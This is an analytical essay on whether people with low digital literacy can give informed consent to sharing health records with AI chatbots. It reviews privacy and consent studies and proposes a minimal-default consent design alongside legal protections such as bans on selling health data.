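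An informed choice has four parts. Suppose Nasreen, who left school at ten, wants a chatbot to explain her diabetes results but not to read a note about her depression. She has to know that she can share one without the other, understand who will hold the results and what they may do with them, weigh a better answer against the risks, and find the right setting and use it correctly.

Digital literacy is the ability to find, understand and use digital services and their settings. It is different from schooling or medical knowledge. A retired nurse may understand a blood test and still struggle to find a setting on her phone. Most available studies instead record people's education or ask them to rate themselves. *Conversational Assistants to support Heart Failure Patients* (2025) used self-ratings, with eight questions about how well participants could find, judge and use health information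 online and six about health literacy. Such answers reflect confidence as well as skill. The researchers then compared which of two chatbots people preferred, but not what data they would share.

### Knowing that a choice exists

Even people who could easily share part of their record often did not know it. Weitzman, Kaci and Mandl (2010), in *Sharing Medical Data for Health Research*, surveyed 151 people in the north-eastern United States who had spent nine months with an early personal health record, which held their medical data and let them share all or part of it. During the trial, users received a message about the sharing feature. At the end, 61 of the 151 (40%) knew they could share their record electronically, and 43 of those 61, or 28% of everyone surveyed, knew they could share just part of it.

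These users had advantages over most patients, since they had volunteered to try a new system and 90% had a college education. Another 96 trial participants did not complete the survey, and they may have known less. Weitzman and colleagues found no differences in awareness between demographic groups, but their sample included too few people without a college education to show much about the effect of education. The survey is also 16 years old. People now share photos and documents from their phones every day, so more of them might expect such a feature.

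The best evidence on people with limited literacy comes from a factory in Lahore, Pakistan, where Pervez, Rahat and colleagues interviewed 34 workers for *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026). The workers were aged 18 to 50 and said they had trouble reading text-heavy phone screens without help. The women had on average two years of schooling and the men just under eight. The researchers spoke to them in Urdu for about 14 minutes each, asking about the permission requests that Android apps display before they use a phone's camera, contacts or location.

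Of the 34 workers, 28 could not recall an app ever asking for permission. The researchers used a printed picture of a typical request to jog people's memories, but seven still said they had never seen one, although they all used Android phones. Some may have forgotten, since people who tap "Allow" several times a week have little reason to remember it.

Others may never have seen a permission request. Eight workers relied on a relative or shopkeeper to install their apps. The requests usually appear during setup, so the helper answers them and the phone's owner does not learn that there was a decision to make. One worker said the girl who had downloaded the apps "told me my data is protected". If a nephew connects his aunt's hospital account to a chatbot, he will probably choose her permissions too.

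Patients often rely on others to ask their health questions as well. At the eye hospital where Ramjee and colleagues tested CataractBot, a doctor estimated that patients ask hardly 10% of the questions and that the people accompanying them ask the rest.

### Understanding where the data go

Most American adults do not know the basic rules on what companies may do with their data. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, gave 17 true-or-false statements to a nationally representative sample of 2,014 adult internet users in August and September 2022. Seventy-seven percent got nine or fewer right, which the researchers counted as a fail.

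HIPAA does not prevent health apps from selling users' data to marketers, but 37% of survey respondents thought it did and 45% did not know. More than half also did not recognise that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without their permission.

The overall score is harder to interpret than the answers to these two statements. Someone who guessed every answer would get eight or nine right on average, so the researchers' pass mark was only slightly above chance. "Don't know" counted as wrong, so people who admitted not knowing could score lower than people who guessed. Some of the statements, such as one about whether travel sites must list the lowest air fares, have little to do with consent to data use. Turow and colleagues conclude that informed consent on a large scale is a myth. For health data, the HIPAA result supports that conclusion better than the 77%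 figure does.

The survey also gives the best available comparison by education. The differences between groups were typically small, and every group, including the most educated, answered fewer than half the statements correctly on average. The sample left out people who do not use the internet, so it cannot show how the least experienced would do.

Interviews with chatbot users reveal similar gaps in understanding. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, talked to 21 US adults who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support. Seven believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their conversations. One woman, who had always signed confidentiality documents with her therapists, assumed that ChatGPT's terms contained the same promise. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they typed.

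The researchers did not measure digital literacy. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and acknowledge that its users tend to be younger and more comfortable with technology. So people with some digital experience have these misunderstandings too.

Chatbot memory confuses people too. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users, most of them university-educated. Some thought a chatbot forgets everything when a conversation ends, and others thought it adds their conversations to the model's training data. A third group more accurately described a program that picks out or summarises important points and keeps them for later. Many admitted they did not know, and even an AI researcher among the participants had never used the feature.

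Each of the mistaken beliefs is true of some products or settings. For example, ChatGPT's temporary chats create no new memories, and OpenAI may train on ordinary conversations if the user's settings allow it. A person can therefore learn something correct about one chatbot and wrongly apply it to another.

The belief that a chatbot's memory ends with the conversation could matter most for health. Someone who mentions a miscarriage and then opens a new chat may think ChatGPT will not remember it, but ChatGPT could save that information without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found that more than 95% of the memories it examined were saved without a request from the user.

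People may also know that a company stores their data but not see why it matters. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024), 11 participants (27%) mentioned that chatbots store and use data, but few participants named any harm that could follow. One thought that a stranger with access to the messages could work out who had written them, but was not sure how anyone could use this to cause harm. Participants made these comments in open answers, so some may have known of dangers they did not think to mention.

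The Lahore workers faced a more basic obstacle. Pervez and colleagues showed them the privacy policy of a real finance app and recorded how far they got:

| Result | Workers |
|---|---|
| Could not read it at all | 8 |
| Could read only letters | 9 |
| Could read small words | 2 |
| Could read it but not understand it | 7 |
| Understood it somewhat | 6 |
| Understood it and could explain it | 2 |

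The policy was in English, which most of the workers struggled with, so the test measured their English as much as their grasp of data use. Some might have understood an Urdu version. Still, English is the usual language of privacy policies in Pakistan, so the test was realistic.

The researchers report that understanding rose with schooling, but their education figures conflict. One table lists 12 workers with at least nine years of education, and another lists two. This discrepancy affects the reported link with education but not the totals above.

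Explaining the words would not have been enough for everyone. Nineteen workers said they did not know why apps request permissions. Three underestimated what a phone can do. One of them was sure that photos could reach other people only if he or she sent them, but an app with access to the phone's storage can copy them in the background.

Research on consent in healthcare does little to fill this gap. *Patient Perspectives and Preferences for Consent in the Digital Health Context* (Kassam, Ilkina and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 studies published between 2010 and early 2022. Only 18 checked whether the results varied with characteristics such as education, age or literacy. Of the 75, 48 came from the United States and one from India. About half asked people about hypothetical situations, which reveals little about how well someone copes with a real consent screen.

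### Weighing benefit against risk

A decision to share can be sensible even if it looks careless. Of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed, 11 took no steps to protect their privacy. Seven of the 11 knew that sharing might harm them but thought the immediate relief mattered more. About half of all participants said that professional care was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One was a transgender woman in a rural area with few therapists. She had no friends to talk to and felt that her family did not understand her problems, so without a chatbot she might have had nobody to confide in.

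Other people share their data because they see no point in resisting. Five of the 11 thought companies would get their data no matter what. Turow and colleagues call this resignation, which they define as people wanting control over what marketers learn about them but believing they have little. By this definition, 74% of American adults were resigned.

The researchers also asked whether people would give a supermarket personal information in return for discounts. Of the 47% who said yes, 81% were resigned. Turow and colleagues take this as evidence that people give up their data because they feel powerless, not because they consider it a fair trade. But 81% is not much higher than the 74% in the whole sample, so resignation does little to explain who accepted the offer. The result does show that people can say "yes" on a consent screen when they would have preferred a different choice.

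People share health information with chatbots even when they consider it sensitive. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, yet many had discussed their health with ChatGPT. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for mental health, found that those who knew a lot about companies' data practices were not consistently more worried or more likely to protect themselves.

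People with limited literacy can weigh a risk well when they have heard about it from someone they know. Most of the Lahore workers had never used a formal financial app, but several had heard what lending apps do with a borrower's contacts. One said the apps "call your cousins and annoy you". Pervez and colleagues cite earlier research that documented this practice, including threats to borrowers' friends and relatives. A worker who avoids a lending app for this reason has made a sound decision, even if he cannot explain what a contacts permission is.

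Similar warnings are less likely to spread about health chatbots. A man whose cousin gets a threatening call knows which app to blame. But he will probably never find out if a company uses his conversation about depression to train a model or choose advertisements, so he won't know to warn his neighbours.

The benefit of sharing data is also hard to judge. To decide whether to share her medicines list, Nasreen needs some idea of how much worse the chatbot's answer would be without it. None of these studies let people compare an answer based on a complete record with one based on a partial record. They show what people fear and what they put up with, but not how people would choose if they could see how withholding data affects the answer.

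### Carrying out the decision

People who know what they want can still choose the wrong setting. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that people misunderstood the names of several chatbot controls. For example, "local-only processing" means that the user's own device processes the data, but some participants thought it determined whether their conversations would appear on their other devices. Participants broadly knew that companies use conversations to improve their models, but they were unsure of the consequences, which makes it hard to judge what opting out of training would achieve.

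People can also misunderstand how long a permission lasts. Pervez and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which a third of participants did not realise that approving an Android request also allowed the app to use the same data later. Those participants had used Android for five years on average. The same mistake with a connected record could give a chatbot access to years of future test results. OpenAI's July prompt let users choose between allowing access once and always, but that helps only people who can read the two options.

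Many chatbot users protect their privacy by changing what they write. Ten of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed took some precaution, and most of them left out names and dates or disguised their situation. One woman, aged 65 to 74, asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a character in a book. Only four of the 21 used technical measures, such as covering a camera or turning off a setting. One of the four had opted out of having ChatGPT trained on her messages but was not sure that OpenAI would honour her choice.

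People can disguise a typed question without knowing how to use a chatbot's menus, which may be why they prefer this method. It does not work for connected records, because once a hospital sends the file, the patient cannot make her diagnosis vaguer or pretend that it belongs to someone else. She has to rely on the settings, which are the part people understand least. *Engagement-Optimized Care* found that the tools companies offered determined what people could do to protect their privacy, however much they knew or worried.

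Reading about a chatbot's privacy settings can cost money. For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 30 students at a women's college in a low-income part of Lahore. The college had no Wi-Fi, and students relied on cheap "social" data packages that covered apps such as WhatsApp and Snapchat but not general web browsing. A student with such a package could use a chatbot inside WhatsApp but might have to pay extra to open its privacy policy on a website.

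Consent requests in India's national health-data network let patients limit the types and dates of records they share. Few patients have had the chance to use these controls, so the network provides little evidence so far about whether ordinary patients can manage them. *From Infrastructure to Impact* (2026) divides the use of the network into three stages: creating a health account, linking records within one hospital or clinic, and retrieving them at another with the patient's consent. Account creation has reached a mass scale, although duplicate accounts inflate the count. Retrieval "remains extremely low".

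Low use does not mean that patients find the consent screen too hard, because a request can appear only if the first hospital has linked the patient's records and the second one asks for them. Many patients may not have digital records to link. *India's Open Digital Health Ecosystem* (Raghavendra, 2025) describes a community health centre on the edge of an Indian city where patients queued in April 2025 with paper records, health booklets and handwritten prescriptions. Pandey, Sharma and Khalid describe the network's adoption among rural and vulnerable people as critically low.

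One advantage of paper records is that a patient can photograph a single page of her booklet for a chatbot and see what she is sharing. But if she cannot read the page, she may not notice that it also mentions another illness.

### Who took part in these studies

Only one of the main studies chose its participants for their limited literacy.

| Study | Participants | Measure of literacy | What the study examined |
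|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman and colleagues | 151 US users of an early personal health record | Education; 90% had been to college | Awareness of full and partial sharing |
| Turow and colleagues | 2,014 US internet users | Education | Knowledge of companies' data practices |
| Kwesi and colleagues | 21 US chatbot users | None | Beliefs about confidentiality, and precautions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 Chinese chatbot users | Education; mostly university | Beliefs about chatbot memory |
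| Pervez and colleagues | 34 factory workers in Lahore | Self-reported trouble reading screens; years of schooling | Phone permissions and a privacy policy |
| Shahnawaz and colleagues | 30 students in workshops and 13 in a two-week trial, Lahore | Current college course | Use of a chatbot about menstrual health |

Pervez and colleagues define low literacy by a UNESCO scale, but they recruited participants for their Lahore factory study by asking whether they had difficulty reading, without first testing their literacy.

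The workers were also discussing financial apps rather than medical records, so they might do better or worse with a chatbot. A permission to "access storage" is abstract, but most people know what it would mean for a neighbour to learn that they have tuberculosis. A worker who could not explain the permission might therefore still know clearly which diagnosis to keep private. But he would also have to recognise the other entries that reveal it, as Daniel would with his HIV tablet, and many well-educated patients lack the medical knowledge to do that.

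CataractBot did not test whether people with low digital literacy can make an informed choice about their data. Its designers set out to include people with little literacy or experience of technology, but the bot had no access to hospital records, so no one had to decide which ones to share.

### Misjudged risks and overlooked ones

These findings support two views of people with low literacy. One is that they need help or protection because they misjudge the risk. Much in the Lahore interviews supports this view, and companies can exploit what people do not know. Pervez and colleagues examined 50 Android apps, most of them financial, and judged that 40 asked for access they did not need. The researchers chose types of app with a history of abuse, so the share among all apps is probably lower. But people with little money and no credit history may turn to these types of app.

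The other view is that people often have good reasons for what they do, and that the usual privacy settings protect against the wrong threat. Research on privacy in South Asia gives this view its strongest support. Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues report in *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* that women in the region own fewer phones and laptops than women elsewhere, and that their families expect them to share their phones and let relatives see what they do online. A woman in this position may worry less about a company keeping her question about contraception than about her brother finding it.

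In the two-week trial by Shahnawaz and colleagues, at least six of the 13 students shared a phone, four with their mothers and two with a sister. Owning a phone did not guarantee privacy. Some students in the earlier workshops had a password that only they knew, but others had no password or one that the whole family knew. One locked her phone against strangers but not relatives. Another, who shared a device, put a separate lock on certain apps. The researchers put their chatbot on WhatsApp partly because women already archived or deleted chats there to keep them private. Most students also preferred typing to speaking when they tried ChatGPT, which the researchers attribute partly to the sensitive subject.

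Behaviour that looks inconsistent to a software designer can make sense in such a household. Chakraborty and Garg (2025) found that married women in rural India avoided being visible online but shared their passwords. The women were expected to hide themselves from outsiders and to have nothing to hide from their families, so refusing to share a password could arouse suspicion.

Naveed, Naveed and colleagues (2022), in *Ask this from the person who*, found that people in South Asia widely used modified versions of apps because these met particular privacy needs. They also found that men and women differed in how they understood privacy and in their access to information about it. A woman may therefore know less about data protection than her husband because she has had less chance to learn, even if a poorly chosen privacy setting could harm her more.

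Most controls in current health chatbots would not help with this problem. Turning off model training, for example, does not stop a sister from reading a conversation. ChatGPT's locked chats are closer to what these women need. But a relative who shares the phone may know how to unlock it, and may ask questions if they discover that the chats have a separate PIN.

This research does not show that people with low digital literacy judge risks well in general. The participants in the menstrual health study were college students who used their phones confidently. They shared phones because of family expectations and limited money, not a lack of skill. Many people who struggle with digital services probably share phones too, but these studies did not measure the overlap.

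The two views also concern different dangers. A woman can know exactly what would happen if her husband read her messages, but not know that an intermediary holds a copy of her hospital record. Her judgement about her husband is a reason to offer better protection on shared phones, but it does not mean that she has given informed consent to the intermediary.

Educated people can also misunderstand how their data is used, but people with low literacy face additional obstacles. A graduate who skips a privacy notice could usually read it later, but many of the Lahore workers could not, because of its language, its length or their limited reading. Pervez and colleagues therefore reject what they call the "deficit model", which assumes that users only need simpler text. They put more weight on the power of app companies, screens designed around English, and the people who install apps for others.

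Family members can help someone choose what data to share, but in doing so they may see information that the person wants to keep from them. If Nasreen cannot read the permission screen, she may ask her daughter to connect the hospital record for her. The daughter can explain the choices and perhaps find a way to leave out the note about depression. But to do that she may have to read the note, and she may be the person Nasreen most wants to hide it from.

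## What helps people choose, and which protections should not depend on their choice?

Nasreen might not need her daughter's help if the chatbot explained the choice in a way she could follow. Researchers have tested several ways of explaining such choices, but mostly with people deciding whether to join medical research. Those people usually decide once, often with staff beside them. A chatbot user is normally alone and may have to decide again with each new question, so an explanation that works in a clinic could work less well on a phone.

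### Shorter notices, pictures and timely prompts

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports six randomised online experiments for the UK government. In one, 1,867 people imagined they were buying insurance for a pet cat. They filled in forms on a made-up price comparison site, then answered eight questions about its privacy policy. The control group saw the main points in a paragraph of text. The other groups saw them in one of three forms:

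- A "layered" notice had headings that opened when people clicked on them. This group scored 4.2% lower than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.
- Icons with short captions replaced the paragraph. This group scored 6.8% higher.
- Small boxes appeared as people typed, explaining how the company would use each piece of information. This group scored 8.9% higher.

The control group answered about 3.4 of the eight questions correctly, and even the best version raised that by only about 0.3. The layered notice may have done badly because people had to click seven times to read it all.

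The icons also lowered people's trust in the company and their interest in its product, possibly because people understood more clearly that the company could make money from their data. If so, a company that explains its practices well may lose customers, which gives it a reason to prefer a notice that few people understand.

Another of the experiments concerned the terms for buying a T-shirt. A question-and-answer summary raised the average number of correct answers by 36%, from 3.4 to 4.6. Most of the improvement was on the terms the summary mentioned, so a chatbot company that wrote such a summary could leave its users ignorant of anything it chose to omit.

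The participants knew they would be asked questions and earned about 10p for each correct answer. Someone who wants to know about a rash has no such reason to read carefully. The experiments also were not about health, and the researchers did not set out to recruit people with low literacy.

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) reported less encouraging results from tests of simplified privacy notices and "warning labels" that listed only the practices people would least expect. Neither helped people understand the notice or changed what they were willing to disclose, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy Disclosures Doesn’t Help*. The payment for correct answers may partly explain why the British results were better.

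Researchers have studied consent forms for medical research in more detail. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve these forms, all from randomised trials. It pooled the results as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

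| Aid | Versions tested | Share that significantly improved understanding | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler or redesigned forms | 22 | 41% | 1.73 |
| Longer discussions | 6 | 50% | 0.53 |
| Video, audio or computer presentations | 16 | 31% | 0.30, possibly due to chance |
| Quizzes with feedback | 3 | 33% | Not pooled |

The pooled figure for forms is hard to believe. It implies that the average person with a new form understood more than about 96% of people with an old one did, yet 13 of the 22 new forms made no significant difference. In a 1998 trial by Davis and colleagues, patients helped rewrite a college-level form so that a 12-year-old could read it, but scores rose only from 56% to 58%. In a 1999 study by Murphy and colleagues, a simple illustrated form for women at risk of HIV raised scores from 70% to 83%.

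Pictures may help people whatever their health literacy. *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions* describes a study in which a form with short sentences, diagrams and pictures was associated with better understanding at every level of health literacy. It also cites two studies in which people understood a simplified form about as well as a traditional one, though even then a shorter form saves time.

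### Video in the user's own language

The best trial with people who had little schooling took place in the Gambia. Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues (2015), in *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia*, randomly assigned 311 adults, more than three-quarters of whom had no formal education, to one of two explanations of a malaria treatment trial. One group watched a film in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof in which members of the trial team acted out what would happen. The other group heard the usual explanation from a staff member in their own language.

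The median comprehension score was 64% with the film and 40% without it. The paper also reports medians of 67% and 68% for the two sexes in the film group, which are inconsistent with an overall median of 64%, but the advantage is large either way. Both groups heard the information in a language they spoke, so translation alone cannot explain the difference. The acted scenes may have helped. The fixed wording may have helped too, because live explanations varied with the skill of the person giving them. The film was also shorter, at 19 minutes instead of 30 to 35.

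In later discussion groups, most people who had not seen the film felt it was morally wrong to leave the trial early, while most of those who had seen it said they were free to leave at any time. Similarly, a patient who thinks that disconnecting their medical record breaks a promise may never do it.

A field assistant chose the right language and played the film in a quiet room, so the trial does not show how well people would manage with their own phones. One participant liked the film but preferred talking face to face because asking questions was easier. A chatbot could play a short film and then answer questions about it, though its answers would need checking.

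Reviews of electronic consent have reached similar conclusions. *Electronic informed consent* found large benefits from sound and pictures for people who could not read or write. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* reviewed 20 studies comparing electronic with paper consent, and none found that people understood the electronic version less well. That review includes the Gambian trial, so its support is not fully independent. Evidence from low-resource settings remains scarce. *Bridging the Gap* (Kaur, Waqas and colleagues, 2025) found only six eligible studies of digital consent in these settings, and four of those were themselves reviews.

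### Questions that check understanding

People can misunderstand even a clear explanation, so some researchers ask questions afterwards. *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006) describes a study of 204 people aged 50 or over, 40% of whom had limited literacy. Staff read a simple consent form aloud and asked seven questions. They explained anything a person got wrong and then asked again.

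On the first try, 28% of participants answered all seven questions correctly. This rose to 80% after a second round and 98% by the end. People with lower literacy needed more rounds. The study did not compare this method with an ordinary consent process, and some people may have learned the right answers without fully understanding them.

In a related method called teach-back, the patient explains the information in her own words. The review *Teach-back* found it effective in 95% of studies. Those studies covered patient education, such as how to take a medicine, and most tested people right after the lesson. They do not show whether a patient would remember a month later who holds her records.

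Staff often fail to check that people have understood what they are agreeing to. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed understanding, mostly by asking whether people had any questions. The paper contrasts this with an analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, in which staff failed to confirm understanding in nearly 83% of cases. A chatbot could ask every user to explain the choice and would not run short of time. If someone kept getting the answer wrong, the safe response would be to share less of their record and still help them.

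### Help from another person

A conversation with someone knowledgeable can help a good deal. In a 1996 trial by Aaronson and colleagues, included in a review by Nishimura and colleagues, cancer patients considering real studies scored 83% on average after an extra telephone call from a nurse, compared with 66% for patients without the call. But an extra conversation with the enrolling doctor made no significant difference in a trial with HIV patients, so the benefit may depend on who talks to the patient and what they discuss.

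None of these trials tested help from a relative, which many of the Lahore workers relied on. A helper can also end up making the decision for the patient. In *Strategies for engaging “hard-to-reach” populations in a panel for digital health research*, an expert who worked in Dutch with vulnerable groups said that a participant would sign a letter he did not understand because the expert told him to. A pharmacist or community health worker might be a better helper than a relative if the patient wants to keep something from her family. The helper should not work for the chatbot company, which benefits when the patient consents.

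### Consent that people can revise

Dynamic consent lets people set their preferences on a website or app and change them later. Kassam and colleagues reviewed 75 studies, including eight of dynamic consent. But 40 (53%) did not report what kind of consent they used, so it is hard to tell which kind produced which result.

Only seven studies (9%) compared different kinds of consent. People preferred more detailed and transparent choices in five of these and broad consent, which asks once for a wide range of uses, in the other two. In one survey of 2,601 people, 73% favoured dynamic consent and 64% would have shared under broad consent. In a study of 31 people, 19 preferred broad consent to choosing between types of research.

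These findings are mostly about what people like. To find out whether dynamic consent works, researchers would need to see whether people update their settings when their wishes change. Kim and colleagues let their Californian patients do this and sent them regular reports on which studies had used their records. But they analysed only the patients' final choices, so their results do not show how often people revised them.

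A chance to revise is more useful if people remember what they agreed to. Afolabi and colleagues estimated from four weeks of results that the typical comprehension score would fall to half its starting level after 67 days with the film and 41 days without it. If memory of a chatbot's permissions fades at a similar rate, a yearly reminder would come too late for most people.

### Why more choices can make decisions worse

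People who want detailed control over how their records are shared may also dread having to use it. *Examining public views on decentralised health data sharing* (Neumann, Davidge and colleagues, 2023) reports on online focus groups with 36 people in England, mostly from health charities and patient groups. The researchers described hypothetical systems that would apply a patient's sharing rules automatically. For example, a man with a rare liver disease could let a research charity use his anonymised record without approving each request.

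Participants wanted as many choices as possible, but worried about the burden and about people who could not make such decisions. One participant with a rare disability, who had taken part in many trials, called the amount of consent "quite onerous". Another asked who would decide which data were necessary, since the patient might lack the time and knowledge. Automation would reduce the number of requests, but a badly chosen rule would cause the same mistake every time.

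In a pilot group, the researchers showed a short animation about the technology, and people spent most of the session trying to understand how it worked. The researchers told later groups only what the system would do for a patient, and those discussions were more useful. A chatbot company could likewise tell Nasreen who will see her results without explaining how the connection works.

Repeated requests add to the burden. Someone who asks five health questions a week and must approve four types of data each time would face more than 1,000 decisions a year. After a while she might tap "Allow" without reading, even when the request is for her psychiatric notes rather than her blood pressure.

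This problem, often called consent fatigue, is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it in digital health. Kassam and colleagues mention it as a reason organisations choose broad consent, but give no measure of how quickly people stop paying attention. Most of the Lahore workers could not recall a permission request, and most ChatGPT Health users let it read their records without asking. Both facts fit consent fatigue, but the workers may never have seen a request, and the ChatGPT users may have preferred convenience.

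The evidence on defaults is stronger. Kim and colleagues assigned their forms at random, and patients shared more when they had to untick items instead of ticking them. The difference was significant for all 59 items, and for 58 of them after the researchers allowed for age, education and other characteristics. However, 40 patients who asked for paper forms could only get the version they had to tick, so the comparison was not fully random.

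If patients had firm views about each item, having to tick or untick it should not have changed their choices. For some of them, the company's default setting would therefore have determined the choice. The effect could be greater for someone who cannot read the screen, although this study did not test that.

The number of choices on the form mattered much less, and significantly affected only nine items after the same adjustments. But the researchers measured what patients shared and did not check whether it matched what they wanted to share, so a long form could still have led to more mistakes.

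Asking less often would not please everyone either. Kassam and colleagues cite a UK survey in which people from ethnic minorities with less education and lower digital literacy were more likely to want researchers to ask before using even anonymised records. But a US survey of veterans found that less educated people were more willing to share without being asked. So low literacy is a poor reason to assume that someone prefers to leave the decision to the company.

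### A design for a first-time user

These findings suggest a design that requires little of the user and makes mistakes easy to reverse. Suppose Nasreen connects her hospital record and asks about her latest diabetes result.

By default, the chatbot starts with only her age, that result and earlier results of the same test. It has no access to her other diagnoses, her medicines or her clinicians' notes. This is less information than the summary that worked well in the Google study, so some answers will be less helpful at first. But her medicines could include an antidepressant, and the chatbot should not receive information about her depression before she has had a chance to refuse.

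If the chatbot needs more information, it asks the user one question aloud in her language. It might explain that some medicines raise blood sugar, ask to see her list of medicines, and warn that the list could reveal other illnesses. If someone is listening, she can reply by tapping a picture. The question should also be short. *Health literacy predicts participant understanding of orally-presented informed consent information* indicates that people with low health literacy can still have trouble understanding consent information when it is spoken.

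If she refuses, the chatbot still answers, but tells her plainly that without seeing her medicines it cannot determine whether one of them raised the result. She can then change her mind, knowing what she would gain.

If she doesn't renew her permission within 30 days, it expires and the company deletes its copy of the data. She can also say "forget my results" or press one large button at any time. Either action disconnects the hospital and deletes the data, the related conversations and any memories drawn from them. When she first connects, the chatbot tells her that she can do this without giving a reason.

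| Element | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small default set | Partly tested | Defaults changed what patients shared with researchers; no one has tested this set |
| One spoken question when more is needed | Partly tested | Timely text boxes helped UK web users; a spoken film helped Gambians with little schooling |
| Statement of what the answer lacks | Untested | No trial of whether it helps people decide what to share |
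| Expiry date | Untested | India's health-data network uses expiry dates; memory of consent information faded within weeks in the Gambia |
| Simple way to undo | Untested | Copilot Health has a single delete button, but no trial with people of low literacy |

No one has tested the elements together. A good trial would ask people with low digital literacy what they want to keep private, then randomly give them either this design or an ordinary permission screen. The main result would be how often the data they shared matched those preferences. The researchers should also check the quality of the chatbot's answers, because the design could protect Nasreen's privacy but leave her with bad advice.

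### Protections that hold whatever the user clicks

Even if this design worked, it would help Nasreen decide only what the chatbot may read. She still could not predict who might buy the company or what an advertiser might infer from her results. Ben-Shahar (2017) told a US congressional committee that simpler notices would not change how consumers or companies behave. He advised lawmakers who saw a need to intervene to look for remedies other than disclosure. The Gambian trial suggests that good explanations can achieve more than he suggested, but a patient who understands a harmful practice may still have to give up the chatbot to refuse it.

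Consent can justify a use of a patient's data only if the patient understands the use and is free to refuse it. Many people do not understand how companies resell data or use it for advertising, and a sale is hard to reverse once the buyer has a copy. These uses also do little to improve the chatbot's answers. Supporters of fixed protections conclude that the law should forbid such uses instead of asking each patient to spot and refuse them.

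A ban on selling health data or using it for advertising would protect Nasreen even if her nephew set up the app and accepted everything. Most current American laws do not go this far. Washington State allows such sales with a signed authorisation, and Utah's ban covers only mental health chatbots.

A limit on retention would require companies to delete health conversations after a fixed time, perhaps a year. This would leave less for a thief to steal or a court to demand, even if the user never opened her settings. It would be a drawback for people with long illnesses, who may want the chatbot to compare this year's symptoms with those of three years ago, but they could keep a copy on their own device and share it again when they needed to.

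A duty of loyalty would forbid a company to use a patient's data against her interests, much as a lawyer may not use a client's secrets against the client. It could cover practices that lawmakers had not thought to ban, such as steering her towards a clinic that pays the company for referrals. But it is vaguer than a ban, so courts would have to decide what her interests were, and companies would not always know in advance whether they were breaking the rule.

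Many people who want more control over their data also want outside oversight. In focus groups held by Neumann and colleagues, participants wanted someone to check companies before they could receive data, and nearly all wanted a named body to turn to if something went wrong. One said the issue was "too serious" to leave unregulated.

But fixed rules bind people who would gladly trade their data for better care. Nearly a quarter of the Californian patients shared everything with every type of researcher. A patient with a rare disease may want as many companies as possible to study her record. And if advertising pays for a free chatbot, a ban could take it away from someone who cannot afford a doctor. Kassam and colleagues describe a study of a health app in which people earning under $10,000 a year were the least worried about privacy and those earning over $75,000 were the most worried.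 A ban could therefore impose richer people's preferences on poorer people.

Supporters can reply that most of this trade would remain legal. Nasreen could still share her whole record to get a better answer, and the patient with a rare disease could give hers to researchers through a separate process, with someone to explain it. In the Californian figures, 47% of patients refused to share anything with for-profit researchers, which also supports caution. People with little money may mind a risk but accept it because they have no better option.

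The reply is less convincing on cost. Companies could still show advertisements that do not use health data, but these would probably earn less, and it is unclear whether free chatbots would get worse or disappear. A government that banned health advertising might therefore need to pay for an alternative for people who depend on free chatbots.

Training on patients' conversations is a harder case than advertising, because it may give later patients better answers. That is closer to the trade that willing patients want to make. A reasonable compromise would be to keep training off until a patient agrees to it, and to ask her separately from the request to read her record.
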